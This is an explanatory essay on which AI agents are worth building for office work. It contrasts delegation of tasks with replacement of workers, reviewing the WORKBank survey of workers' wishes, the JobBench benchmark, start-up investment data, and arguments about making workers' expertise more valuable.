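# Building AI agents for the tasks workers want to delegate: the case, the measurement problems and the objections

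## What it means to delegate a task and to replace a worker

An AI agent is software that plans and carries out a multi-step task for someone, using other software tools. Developers build agents for programming, customer support and a growing range of other office work. Designers have to decide how much of the work an agent should do. It can relieve workers of tasks they would rather not do, or it can do a whole job, so the employer no longer needs the worker. Economists and AI researchers disagree about which agents are worth building, and much of the disagreement stems from different views of how a job relates to its tasks.

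### A job and its tasks

A credit analyst works out how risky it would be to lend money to a person or a company. About 67,800 people in the United States held this job in 2024, at a median wage of $80,970 a year. O*NET's *Credit Analysts*, an entry in a US government database of occupations, lists eleven tasks. Six of them are enough to show what the job involves:

- calculating financial ratios from a customer's accounts
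- comparing the customer's profits and credit history with those of similar firms
- judging from the data how risky the loan would be
- completing the loan application for the committee that approves loans
- talking to customers to settle complaints and verify transactions
- contacting customers who have fallen behind, to collect payment

Suppose an agent takes over calculating the ratios. The analyst still does the other five tasks, and so has delegated a task but kept the job. If the agent also makes the comparisons, scores the risk and fills in the application, and the bank moves the customer calls to its call centre, all six tasks still get done but the bank no longer has a credit analyst.

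But people can lose their jobs well before an agent can do all of their work. At a hypothetical bank, ten analysts each spend a fifth of the week on ratios and comparisons. If an agent does that part and nobody has to check it, eight analysts can handle the same number of applications. The bank would need a quarter more applications to keep all ten busy. Otherwise, two of them may lose their jobs, even if all ten were glad to delegate the task.

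A task is one recurring piece of work with its own result, and a job is the bundle of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. An occupation is broader still. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) notes that it combines jobs with different mixes of tasks. For example, a credit analyst at one bank may spend half the week chasing late payers, while a credit analyst at another bank makes no phone calls.

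Automation means that an AI system does a task that a person did before, with little or no human involvement. Augmentation means that it helps a person who keeps doing the task and stays responsible for it. An agent that writes the risk report and sends it straight to the loan committee automates the task, while one that drafts the report for the analyst to correct and sign augments the analyst's work. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) grades human involvement on a five-level Human Agency Scale, from H1, where the agent handles the task alone, to H5, where it cannot function without continuous human involvement.

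"Automate" and "augment" both describe what happens to a task, and they become less clear when people apply them to a whole job. Automating the calculation of ratios might well augment the analyst, who can then get through more files or spend longer on the hard ones.

Displacement, the harm people usually fear, is a loss of employment, hours or pay because a machine does work that employers used to pay people for. It covers the two analysts who lose their jobs, and it would also cover all ten if the bank instead cut everyone's paid week by a fifth. Tasks can change a lot without displacement. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) gives the example of smartphones, which probably changed the way many workplaces run but are unlikely to have put many people out of work. Digital cameras did displace workers. The number of photographic process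 workers in the United States fell from 86,300 in 2004 to 28,800 in 2014 and 9,200 in 2023.

### What the standard task list can and cannot show

Most research on AI and work takes its tasks from O*NET, which has more than 19,000 task statements and data on 923 occupations. The Department of Labor updates it by continually surveying workers in each occupation and, in some cases, occupation experts. A software agent could do only a small part of the list. Shao and colleagues kept only tasks that people can do on a computer and that come up more than once a month, in occupations that mainly use computers, which left 2,131 tasks in 287 occupations.

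Researchers use the list mainly to estimate exposure, meaning how far AI could do or speed up a task, whether or not anyone uses it that way. The best-known scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou and colleagues, 2023). As *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) explains, they count a task as exposed if a tool built on a language model would cut the time it takes by at least half, with no loss of quality. By that rule, about 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half. The numbers depend heavily on which model rates the tasks. A replication that Lund and colleagues describe applied the same rule with three newer models and found that average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6.

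Even a perfect exposure score for calculating ratios would not show whether the credit analyst will get a faster tool or be laid off. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, published in August 2026, cautions that exposure implies nothing about job loss, productivity or wages, and that the categories do not separate automation from augmentation. Whether exposure leads to displacement depends on several decisions by the employer, such as whether to buy the technology, whether to use it for this particular task, and what to do with the time it saves.

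A list of tasks also may not describe a job accurately. Lund and colleagues argue that it leaves out tacit knowledge, relationships and the way one piece of work feeds into another. An analyst who takes a complaint call might learn that a customer paid late because of a flooded warehouse, which would change the risk judgment on the next loan. The list treats the call and the judgment as unrelated items. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that their exposure analysis would largely fail if the breakdown into tasks misrepresents how people do most of their work.

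### How machines change the mix of tasks

Economists who study automation mostly use a task model, which treats production as a list of tasks, each done by either people or machines. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes how more tasks move to machines as AI improves or gets cheaper. By itself, that shift lowers the demand for human work.

Automation can also raise demand for the tasks people still do, because it can make the product cheaper and customers may then buy more of it. Machovec and colleagues argue that AI suits many of software developers' tasks, but that cheaper software could lead to much more software being made. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected 17.9% more developers between 2023 and 2033. For credit analysts it projected a fall of 3.9%, from 73,700 to 70,800, on the grounds that credit rating mainly involves reducing a lot of financial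 data to an overall judgment, which AI does well. The 2024 count of 67,800 was already below the projection for 2033, though one year's change in such a small occupation could be partly noise.

The other force that counters displacement is new work. Technology also creates tasks that people do better than machines, and these always raise the demand for labour. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call this the reinstatement effect. At the bank, somebody might have to audit the loan applications that the agent rejects. But nothing guarantees that new tasks arrive fast enough to offset displacement. Using three decades of US data, they attribute the slowdown in employment growth to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. The data predate the use of language models in offices, so they tell us little about the size of these forces now,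 but they do show that the balance can shift against workers.

The analyst's remaining tasks may not stay together in one job, although the simple form of the model assumes they do. Employers decide how to divide tasks into jobs, and *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) describes the trade-off they face. A broad job needs someone with every skill it involves, and the employer pays for the expensive skill even while the worker does simple tasks. Narrow jobs avoid that waste but require hand-offs, which take time. AI affects both sides of this trade-off. If checking the agent's ratios takes less skill than calculating them did, a broad job becomes cheaper to staff and the bank has a reason to merge jobs, whereas easier hand-offs would give it a reason to split them.

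What happens to a particular job then depends on how closely its tasks are linked. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) reports the theory that AI can take over one task when the links are weak, leaving a narrower human job, while strong links can keep the job whole. Debt collection looks weakly linked to the rest of the analyst's job, since somebody who has never read a balance sheet could do it. Talking to customers and judging their risk look more strongly linked, at least if the conversations inform the judgment.

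### Three meanings of "good for the worker"

When people say that an agent is good for workers, they may mean that workers got what they asked for, that the working day feels less tedious or more absorbing, or that pay, hours or job security improve. These are different ideas of welfare and need different evidence.

Delegation desire is how much a person says they want an AI agent to do a given task for them, assuming it could. In their survey of US workers, Shao and colleagues asked about this separately from how much people enjoy the task, leaving salary aside, and how worried they would be about losing their job if an AI could do the task completely.

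For the credit analyst all three can improve together. Say the bank has a backlog of applications. The agent clears the routine part, the analyst moves on to harder cases, learns from them and earns a raise. It is just as easy to imagine them coming apart:

- The analyst asks to be rid of the ratios and the bank agrees. But the ratios, dull as they were, filled the quiet hour between phone calls, and now that hour goes to calling people who cannot pay. The wish came true, the salary is the same and the day is worse.
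- At another bank the spare time goes to interesting cases and everybody enjoys the work more. A year later two analysts leave and the bank replaces neither, because eight people can now do the work of ten. Anyone hoping to become an analyst there has lost something too, and nobody asked them.
- A third analyst is proud of writing risk reports and never wanted help with them. The bank brings in an agent that drafts them anyway. The analyst likes the work less, but can handle larger loans and earns more.

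Workers who want to delegate a task are expressing a preference about their own day, but their pay and job security depend on what the employer does next and on what other workers delegate. A bank's hiring plans hardly change if one analyst hands off calculating ratios, but they may well change if all the analysts do, even though no individual analyst chose that outcome.

### Licklider, Engelbart and the question of whose wishes count

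The hope that machines will take over the drudgery and leave people the interesting part is much older than AI agents. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) based this hope on a record of his own working hours from the spring and summer of 1957. He found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. On one occasion he spent several hours calculating to put six sets of measurements into comparable form, and then needed a few seconds to see what they meant.

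Licklider proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. He contrasted this with systems that designers had tried and failed to automate fully, where the remaining operators were "there more to help than to be helped". He was willing to concede that machines would one day do most thinking better than people, and allowed 15 years for the partnership before then, though he added that this "may be 10 or 500".

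*Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) turned the idea into a research programme. Engelbart defined augmenting someone's intellect as increasing their ability to approach, understand and solve a complex problem. His example is an architect who works at a large screen with a computer he calls the "clerk". The architect does the designing, while the clerk draws the excavation, looks things up in handbooks and works out that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Engelbart wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person and their tools, language and methods, and he judged it by the problems that person could then solve.

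The enhancement framing, which descends from this work, holds that agents should be designed and judged by what they add to workers' output, abilities and satisfaction. The standard is attractive, but in both examples the work that the scientist and the architect would gladly hand over is work that an assistant or a clerk is paid to do. Licklider mentions the hours he spent instructing an assistant how to plot graphs, and Engelbart called the architect's computer a "clerk".

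The people who do a task now are the obvious ones to ask whether developers should build an agent for it, since they know the task best and have to live with the result. But they may misjudge how delegating it will affect their pay, and the harm may fall on someone else. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, use a test that does not depend on anyone's wishes: a technology is pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Expertise here means know-how that a valuable task requires and few people have. Others doubt that preferring augmentation to automation is a very useful guide, because automating one task can make an analyst more valuable, while a helpful assistant can let a bank hire people with less training. For now, employers and developers decide, and Acemoglu and colleagues think the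 leading firms see more profit in automating expertise than in adding to it.

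## The case for building what workers want to hand over

Shao and colleagues think workers should have more influence over which agents developers build. They complain that earlier research on AI and work often emphasised "the interests of capital", because it concentrated on a few profitable tasks such as coding and paid too little attention to what workers value. They propose asking the people who do each task whether they want an agent to take it over, and using the answers to guide research, investment and deployment. They would also consider whether an agent can do the task, and they expect many useful agents to work alongside a person.

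There are four arguments for building agents for the tasks workers want to delegate: workers know their tasks best, they should have a say in their own work, they will resist tools they do not want, and investment follows profit more than need. Any one of these could be true even if the others are false.

### Four reasons to ask workers

The argument from knowledge is that workers can see things about their tasks that developers cannot. Shao and colleagues asked logistics analysts how much they wanted AI to do each of their tasks. Applying analytic methods to predict how a supply operation will run scored 4.33 out of 5, while contacting vendors to find out which materials are available scored 1.50, which tied for the lowest score in the whole survey. A developer might have guessed the opposite, assuming that analysts enjoy the analysis and would happily hand over the contact with vendors.

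The argument from voice is that workers should have a say because they live with the result. In *What Workers Really Want from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Shao calls workers "the ones most affected by these changes". Trade unions made the same complaint before AI agents existed. Stanford HAI's *Augmentative AI and the future of work* (2019) quotes Mary Kay Henry, then president of the Service Employees International Union, as saying that fast-food workers had "zero access or opportunity" to contribute to the design of AI systems. Her complaint would stand even if the systems had turned out well. But other people may deserve a say too. Court clerks are keen for AI to tell people when to appear in court (4.33), and those people also have a stake in the decision because a wrong message could make them miss a hearing.

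Employers may gain little from imposing AI tools that workers don't accept. One editor in the survey said that, if forced to use AI, they would use it for basic grammar and check every suggestion "against my own knowledge very carefully". An employer who imposes the tool on this editor pays for the software and may save very little editing time. This prediction is plausible, but Shao and colleagues did not study agents in workplaces to see whether unwanted ones fail more often.

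The argument from investment is the reason anyone needs to intervene. A survey of workers would change little if developers were already building the agents that workers want. Shao and colleagues think developers are not doing so, and they tried to test this with data, which they did not do for the acceptance argument.

### How the survey worked

The survey produced a database called WORKBank, which combines ratings from 1,500 workers in 104 occupations with ratings from 52 AI experts and covers 844 tasks that people can do on a computer. Shao and colleagues collected the data between January and May 2025. They found most of the workers through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research, and the rest through the freelance marketplace Upwork, LinkedIn and flyers. They started with 1,676 people, then dropped occupations with fewer than ten participants.

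Each worker went through these steps:

1. The worker answered five open questions aloud, in what the researchers call a mini-interview. The questions covered their job, their usual tasks, the software they use, how they do their three most time-consuming tasks, and how they imagine using AI in their daily work.
2. The worker then saw tasks from their own occupation, and skipped any they had never done.
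3. For each remaining task, they rated their worry about losing their job and their enjoyment of the task.
4. Only then did they rate how much they wanted an AI to do the task for them, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). Anyone who answered 3 or higher chose reasons from a list.
5. Finally, they rated how far the task depends on physical action, uncertain or high-stakes decisions, expertise and dealing with people, and then how much they would need to collaborate with the AI.

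The questions were deliberately ordered so that workers thought about two good reasons for keeping a task before saying how much they wanted to delegate it. The spoken interview had a similar purpose, since people can describe more fully how they work by talking than by typing.

The last rating uses the Human Agency Scale. Between H1, where the agent works alone, and H5, where it needs a person throughout, there are three middle levels:

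- **H2:** the agent needs a person at a few key points to do its best work.
- **H3:** the agent and the person are equal partners, and together do better than either would alone.
- **H4:** the agent needs human input to complete the task.

Shao and colleagues designed the scale as a counterpart to the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, which are based on what the machine can do. A higher level is not inherently better. They treat H1 and H2 as supporting automation and H3 to H5 as supporting augmentation.

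The 52 experts, including 25 PhD students and 15 people working in industry, rated the same tasks for what agents could do at the time and how much human involvement each task would need. At least two experts rated each task. They agreed only moderately, scoring 0.54 for capability and 0.51 for human involvement on a measure where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### What workers wanted

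For 46.1% of the tasks, workers' average desire to hand the task to an AI was above 3 ("moderately" on the scale). Only 7.1% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and only 6.2% averaged 2 or less. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, reports the main result as "46.1% of workers", but the figure is a share of tasks. A task can average above 3 even if many of the people who do it would rather keep it.

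Most of the tasks at the top of the list are record-keeping and routine administration. Tax preparers rated scheduling appointments with clients 5.00 out of 5, and payroll clerks rated adjusting pay after earlier errors 4.60. In 69.38% of answers of 3 or higher, workers said automation would free up time for higher-value work. They also said that automating the task would improve the quality of their work (46.6%), that the task was repetitive or tedious (46.6%), or that it was stressful or mentally draining (25.5%).

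The most popular reason, freeing time for higher-value work, depends on the employer. A payroll clerk who hands over tasks gets higher-value work only if the employer has some and assigns it to the clerk. Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the study, told Stanford HAI that the findings suggest agents can relieve workers of tedious tasks "rather than displacing workers". The survey is good evidence that many workers hope for this, but it doesn't cover what their employers intend to do.

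Workers in arts, design and media were much less interested. Only 17.1% of their tasks averaged above 3. Editors gave 1.60 to writing stories and articles, and graphic designers gave 1.78 to creating designs and layouts. One art director still wanted AI to make the workflow less "repetitive and tedious", but did not want it to create content. A survey about whether people want AI in their jobs would miss that distinction, which is a reason to ask about individual tasks.

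When workers described how they imagined using AI, 28.0% expressed fear or another negative feeling. Of those, 45.0% did not trust AI to be accurate or reliable, 23.0% feared for their jobs, and 16.3% thought AI lacked human qualities. Stanford HAI's article leaves out the 28.0% and reports that 45% of people doubted AI's accuracy. Among everyone surveyed, about 13% expressed that doubt and about 6% mentioned losing their jobs. The question did not ask about worries, so people who didn't mention their jobs may still fear losing them.

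On the Human Agency Scale, workers in 47 of the 104 occupations chose H3 most often, and editors were the only group who most often chose H5. Shao and colleagues treat the choice of H3 as a wish for equal partnership, although workers were asked how much collaboration would be needed. Workers chose a higher level of human involvement than the experts did for 47.5% of tasks, and the same level for 26.9%. In 16 occupations, including computer programmers and travel agents, the experts thought agents could do most of the tasks alone.

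A worker can want to delegate some tasks and work in partnership with an agent on others. A tax preparer, for example, could hand over appointment scheduling completely and still want to go through each return with an agent. A mixture of agents would probably suit this worker best, with some working alone and others built to take corrections.

Shao and colleagues also used the experts' ratings to explore which skills might matter more in future. They ranked skills by their average wage today and by how much human involvement the related tasks need. Training and teaching others came 21st for wages but second for human involvement, while analysing information ranked lower for human involvement than for wages. This is at most an early hint about wages, because the rank for training and teaching rests on just four tasks, and tasks that need more human involvement do not necessarily pay better.

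### Where wishes and capability meet

The 844 tasks fall into four zones, based on what the workers want and what the experts think agents can do. For each zone, the table shows its share of the tasks and one example.

| Zone | Do workers want to delegate? | Were agents capable in early 2025? | Share of tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green Light | Yes | Yes | 43.1% | Tax preparers scheduling appointments with clients |
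| Red Light | No | Yes | 31.6% | Logistics analysts contacting potential vendors |
| R&D Opportunity | Yes | No | 12.7% | Creating production schedules |
| Low Priority | No | No | 12.6% | Ticket agents tracing lost baggage |

Stanford HAI's article gives production schedules as an example of the R&D Opportunity Zone. The other three examples probably fit their zones. They are the tasks with the highest or lowest desire scores in the occupations that Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology writer, lists for each zone.

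Shao and colleagues recommend deploying agents for Green Light tasks and doing more research on R&D Opportunity tasks. They urge caution in the Red Light Zone, where agents may meet resistance from workers or cause wider social harm, and consider Low Priority tasks less urgent. The two high-desire zones contain 55.8% of tasks, but only 46.1% of tasks had an average desire rating above 3, so these zones must include some tasks with an average of 3 or lower.

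This scheme depends heavily on what workers want. Even in early 2025, the experts rated agents as capable of about three quarters of the tasks, and for all of those, only workers' desire to delegate determines whether the scheme says "go ahead" or "be careful". Desire and capability are almost unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.17), so developers cannot assume that people want to give up the tasks agents do well. As agents improve, capability will rule out fewer tasks, and the scheme will depend even more on workers' wishes.

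### A benchmark built from workers' wishes

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *JobBench*, used the survey to build a test for agents. They argue that choosing benchmark tasks by economic value tells "a replacement story", in which the agent stands in for the employee, and they want developers to aim for enhancement instead. They started with WORKBank occupations whose average desire to delegate was above 3, ranked them by total wages, and chose 35. People with experience in those occupations then helped write 130 test tasks based on duties that workers wanted to delegate.

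Starting from what workers want to hand over can change what developers work on, as the example of a reporter shows. In GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of economically valuable tasks, the agent has to edit a story from a packet of sources that somebody has already put together. The reporters in WORKBank most wanted help with checking sources, so in the corresponding JobBench task the agent gets several years of water-quality data and government guidance. It has to work out which communities had unsafe levels before it prepares the material for publication.

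When Li and colleagues published JobBench in May 2026, the best of 36 combinations of model and software scored 45.9% on the harder half of the tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 38.9% on that half and 83.0% on GDPval. This gap doesn't show that agents are worse at the work people want to delegate, because the two benchmarks differ in scoring and difficulty. The GDPval score is the share of tasks on which the agent matched or beat a human expert, while an agent earns credit on JobBench only when it passes every check in a chain of reasoning. JobBench is also harder by design, with conflicting files and more steps.

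A bigger difficulty for the enhancement argument is that the JobBench agent works alone for up to an hour, with nobody to answer its questions or correct it, whereas workers in WORKBank most often chose equal partnership. JobBench accounts for which tasks workers want to delegate, but not how they want to work with the agent. A newspaper could use an agent that does well on the source-checking task to give reporters more time for interviews, or to employ fewer reporters. Li and colleagues warn against using the benchmark to decide whether AI can replace workers.

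### Does investment ignore what workers want?

To find out where money was going, Shao and colleagues looked at Y Combinator, which invests in many young start-ups. In April 2025 they took all 5,156 companies listed on its website and used a small language model to pick out the 1,723 that worked on AI. The model then matched each company's description to tasks in WORKBank, and one company could match several tasks. They found that 41.0% of the matches fell in the Red Light and Low Priority zones, and called this a critical mismatch.

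Those two zones contain 44.2% of the tasks, so start-ups choosing tasks at random would have put slightly more than 41.0% of the matches there. The 41.0% share therefore doesn't show that start-ups favor agents nobody wants. Shao and colleagues found no significant difference between the zones in the number of companies per task, and the growth in newly funded companies since 2006 looks much the same in all four.

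So these start-ups seem to take little account of whether workers want to delegate a task or keep it. Shao and colleagues object to this, which is reasonable for anyone who thinks investment should favour tasks that workers want to delegate. But the numbers are not evidence that investors prefer the tasks workers want to keep.

Even the 41.0% is hard to interpret. The language model judged whether the people who do a task were intended users of the company's product, whereas the survey asked whether workers wanted AI to do the task completely. A start-up that sells graphic designers a better sketching tool could therefore count as building something unwanted, even if designers love it. The method also ignores funding, so each match counts the same whether the start-up has raised a few hundred thousand dollars or a few hundred million.

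The stronger evidence of a mismatch is that a few occupations attract most of the attention. The five occupations with the most matches were managers of computer systems, programmers, systems engineers, software testers and business intelligence analysts. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) found a similar pattern in benchmarks. It compared 72,342 benchmark tasks with employment and pay across 1,016 US occupations and concluded that agent development centres on programming, while most human work and economic value lie elsewhere.

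The mismatch between agent benchmarks and economic value supports the complaint that developers neglect many workers, but it counts against the claim that they do so because they follow profit. If profit alone guided them, the benchmarks should match economic value more closely. Developers may be building for work they understand, or for work where it is easy to check whether the agent succeeded. However, benchmarks do not directly measure investment, and a start-up may see a market that total wages do not capture.

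Usage data are also inconclusive. Shao and colleagues found that the ten occupations with the highest average desire to delegate accounted for only 1.26% of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in the winter of 2024–25. They see this as a sign of unmet need. But the share could also be low because those occupations are small, because their workers had not yet tried Claude, or because a chatbot cannot do many of the tasks people would give to an agent.

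Li and colleagues repeated the start-up analysis with data up to early 2026. Of 2,283 AI-related companies, 2,089 matched at least one of their 35 high-desire occupations. This looks more encouraging for workers, although an occupation with a high average desire for delegation can still include tasks people want to keep. The companies also focused somewhat more on occupations where agents scored poorly. Compared with research papers, they focused more on customer service representatives and financial managers, by 4 to 5 percentage points. Li and colleagues interpret this as a preference for lucrative work, but they had selected the 35 occupations partly for their total wages, so their data provide only limited evidence about how much profit influences companies' choices.

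Profit should have less influence on research papers, and Shao and colleagues found more of them in the R&D Opportunity Zone. But of the 1,222 agent papers they matched to tasks, 1,169 matched the same one, applying expertise and innovation to create or use new technology. Almost any paper about AI agents fits that description, so the match is little help in predicting whose work the research will make easier.

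### If wishes are a poor guide to welfare

If workers' lives often did not improve after they handed over the tasks they wanted to hand over, that would weaken some of the four arguments more than others. These workers might be like the credit analyst who gladly gave up calculating ratios and then had to spend the time chasing people who could not pay.

The argument from knowledge would lose most of its force. Reporters would still know that checking sources takes up their time, and a developer would still need to learn this from them to build a useful agent. But they have no special knowledge of what the newspaper will do with the saved hours, so their experience is a much better reason to trust their description of the task than their forecast of life without it.

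The complaint about investment would also be weaker, because it relies on workers' wishes as a measure of need. Developers would still be concentrating on programming, but if workers' wishes did not reflect their welfare, moving money towards the tasks workers want to delegate might not help them.

The acceptance argument would still hold, since people resist tools they dislike whether or not the tools would be good for them. It is mainly an argument about the employer's costs, though, and it applies only while the employer needs the workers' cooperation. The editor can make a bad tool expensive by checking every suggestion, but not after being replaced. Employers could also respond to resistance by promoting the tool harder instead of building a different one.

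The strongest argument is that workers should have a say over their own work. We do not usually think people lose their right to vote if they vote against their own interests, and the same could be true of a say over one's work. Shao and colleagues come close to this view when they discuss workers who might give a low rating because they fear for their jobs. They call such resistance "a critical input". Such a rating is misleading evidence of whether a task is tedious, but it clearly shows that the worker objects to the agent.

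However, if the main reason for asking workers is to give them a say, a national survey is a weak way to do it. On average, fewer than ten people rated each task, and no employer has to act on their answers. Respondents could not set conditions or change their minds after trying the agent. Workers negotiating with their own employer could do both, and they could also ask for things the survey didn't offer, such as a guarantee that nobody will lose their job because an agent saves time.

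## The case for building what makes workers' expertise more valuable

Workers can bargain with an employer over an agent only while the employer needs them. Some economists therefore judge agents by how they affect the value of workers' skills, whether or not any worker asked for the agents. By that standard, an agent that all the workers like could still be bad to build if it made their skills less valuable.

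### The Turing Trap

In *The Turing Trap*, Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that researchers have put too much effort into machines that imitate people, and that most workers would gain more from machines that extend what people can do. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test, which a machine passes if people cannot tell its answers from a person's. Three years after the paper, Brynjolfsson co-wrote the survey of what workers want to delegate.

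Brynjolfsson's main reason is bargaining power. If a machine can do what a person already does, the employer can choose between them, so the person can't ask for much more than the machine costs. An employer whose machine is useful only together with a person needs both, and the person can claim a share of the extra income. Jet engines let each pilot carry passengers much further in an hour, and demand for air travel grew so much that airlines employed more pilots. He defines augmentation as enabling people to do things they never could before, which is stricter than helping someone with a task they keep.

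Some of this power comes from knowledge. A credit analyst may know which local builders pay late but always pay. The bank cannot own that knowledge while it is only in the analyst's head, so it has a reason to keep the analyst happy. Once an agent has learned it, the bank can copy that knowledge to every branch.

In the extreme case, machines do nearly everything and most people live on whatever the people who control the machines decide to share. The economy could easily be rich enough to support everyone. The trap is that people whose work nobody needed could do little to resist if the payments shrank.

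Brynjolfsson also expects imitation to create less wealth. He imagines that Daedalus, the inventor of Greek myth, had automated all the work of ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had free pottery and leisure, but nothing like modern health or living standards, because most of the value people have created since then comes from goods that did not yet exist.

Economists disagree about how far technology determines bargaining power. Brynjolfsson considers technology the biggest single reason real wages fell over forty years for Americans with only a high-school education. The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* attributes slow wage growth to deliberate policy decisions that strengthened employers, and little of it to technology. Both could be partly right. An analyst the bank can't replace has some leverage,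 but not much if no other bank in town is hiring.

### What makes expertise valuable

Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology pro-worker if it makes human expertise more valuable. Many useful technologies fail this test. Acemoglu and colleagues admit that the test sounds innocuous, since few people would object to its goal.

The value of expertise depends heavily on how scarce it is. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both save lives by preventing collisions, but in the United States the guards typically earn around $40,000 a year and the controllers about $145,000. Almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard in one to three days, while a controller needs years of classes and then thousands of hours of apprenticeship.

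Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five kinds, and take most of their examples from the work of electricians:

| Kind of technology | Example | Effect on the value of expertise | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Labour-augmenting:** workers do their existing tasks better or faster | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | Ambiguous |
| **Capital-augmenting:** existing machines improve | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | Ambiguous |
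| **Automating:** machines take over workers' tasks | A robot that installs cables | Down | No |
| **Expertise-levelling:** less expert people can do experts' tasks | A pulse oximeter, which reads blood oxygen through the skin | Up for newcomers, possibly down for experts | Ambiguous |
| **Task-creating:** people have new tasks that need new know-how | Fibre-optic and ethernet networks | Up | Yes |

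A better tool for electricians is only "ambiguous" because it can lower their income as well as raise it. Suppose an electrician wires ten rooms a week at $100 each, and a new cable stripper lets them wire fifteen. If competition between electricians pushes the price down to $60 a room, weekly income falls from $1,000 to $900, while at $80 a room it would rise to $1,200. The tool makes the electrician more productive either way, but customers may get all of the benefit.

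The robot could make cabling cheaper and lead to far more of it without bringing back electricians' work, because robots would do the extra installations too. Electricians would also lose the value of their training. That loss would be small if anyone could learn the skill in a few hours.

New tasks are different because employers want the know-how before many people have it. US statistics first listed data scientists as an occupation in 2018, and by 2024 there were 246,000 of them, with median earnings of $113,000. But new jobs don't always pay well. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, and the pay was low because plenty of people could do the work or quickly learn it.

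New tasks may raise the value of human expertise in general without helping the workers whose old tasks disappeared. Acemoglu and colleagues write that task-creating technology "creates only winners", but the history they describe suggests that this claim needs qualifying. Between 1940 and 1980, new kinds of skilled work appeared in factories and offices, where machines were also replacing people. After 1980, much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial, and often required far more formal education. Most people without degrees who lost work to automation could not move into these new jobs.

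### Three imagined tools for aircraft mechanics

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate their test with three hypothetical AI tools for the people who inspect and repair aircraft. About 161,000 people did this work in the United States in 2024, earning a median of $79,000 a year. They need vocational training and have to pass federal exams to become certified.

The Automator is an AI system that lets "any kid with a screwdriver" maintain a plane by wearing a hard hat with cameras and sensors and following the AI's instructions. Airlines would stop paying for training they no longer needed, and existing mechanics would have to compete with almost anyone who could use basic tools. Mechanics' pay would therefore fall, even if robots never took over the manual work and airlines hired more people. But some of the new mechanics would otherwise have had worse-paid jobs, and pilots and crews would spend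 less time grounded.

Something similar happened to taxi drivers when phone apps replaced knowledge of the streets. The number of US taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose from about 289,000 in 2000 to 780,000 in 2018, while their average earnings fell from 67% to 55% of the economy-wide average. Acemoglu and colleagues do not count ride-hailing as pro-worker, although they acknowledge that the people who gained the opportunity to drive vastly outnumber those who were already drivers.

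The Assistant is for trained mechanics, who upload photographs, diagnostic data and notes. It recommends tests and repairs, fills in the paperwork and generates realistic practice cases. Mechanics learn faster and can take on rare and complicated faults, which should make their expertise more valuable. But the most experienced mechanics now have to compete with juniors for work that used to be theirs. The Assistant is therefore partly task-creating and partly expertise-levelling.

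Liftoff is a tool that trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, first in simulations and then with live support. The mechanics learn scarce skills in a growing industry, and there are almost no existing spacecraft mechanics for them to undercut. Acemoglu and colleagues call it "unequivocally" pro-worker but concede that it may be a rare case.

It may also be temporary. In a few years Liftoff's first trainees will be the established experts, and a better version will bring them new competitors. Acemoglu and colleagues anticipate this but are not very worried, on the grounds that most people dislike competition. But the expansion of spaceflight creates the new tasks, and Liftoff only helps people learn them. The same software would be expertise-levelling in an industry that already had enough mechanics. Classifying a training tool therefore requires knowing how fast demand for the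 skill is growing as well as what the tool does.

The real examples leave similar doubts. Schneider Electric, an electrical equipment maker, has an assistant that reportedly halves the time engineers spend on maintenance reports. Acemoglu and colleagues expect it to raise demand for engineers and electricians, but have no wage data. They also praise a chatbot that a Chinese delivery platform built so that workers with hearing impairments could handle calls with customers. Those workers had received more bad reviews than comparable colleagues, and the chatbot closed the gap. The tool's appeal is easy to see, but by the five categories it looks like expertise-levelling, since it enabled one group of workers to do something their competitors already did.

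### Why companies might build too few of these tools

If such tools make workers more productive, companies should want to buy them. But at the launch event described in The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026), Acemoglu warned that creating new tasks "is not the direction that AI is going". The evidence for this is thin, since Acemoglu and colleagues rely on anecdotes in their essay and concede that no authoritative estimates exist. In the working-paper version, they write that market failures "may lead to underinvestment", which fits the evidence better than the claim in the Brookings abstract that these failures lead to "systematic underinvestment".

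They do have a plausible account of why it might happen. Some managers want to depend less on their staff, especially when they are in conflict with a union, and others want a larger share of the profits. Suppose a product earns $10 million a year, and the workers who know how to make it are hard to replace, so they get $4 million of that on top of what they could earn elsewhere. The company can install a machine that reduces the total to $9 million but makes those workers replaceable. Shareholders then get up to $9 million instead of $6 million, so the company has a reason to buy a machine that makes production less efficient. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks where workers earn this premium.

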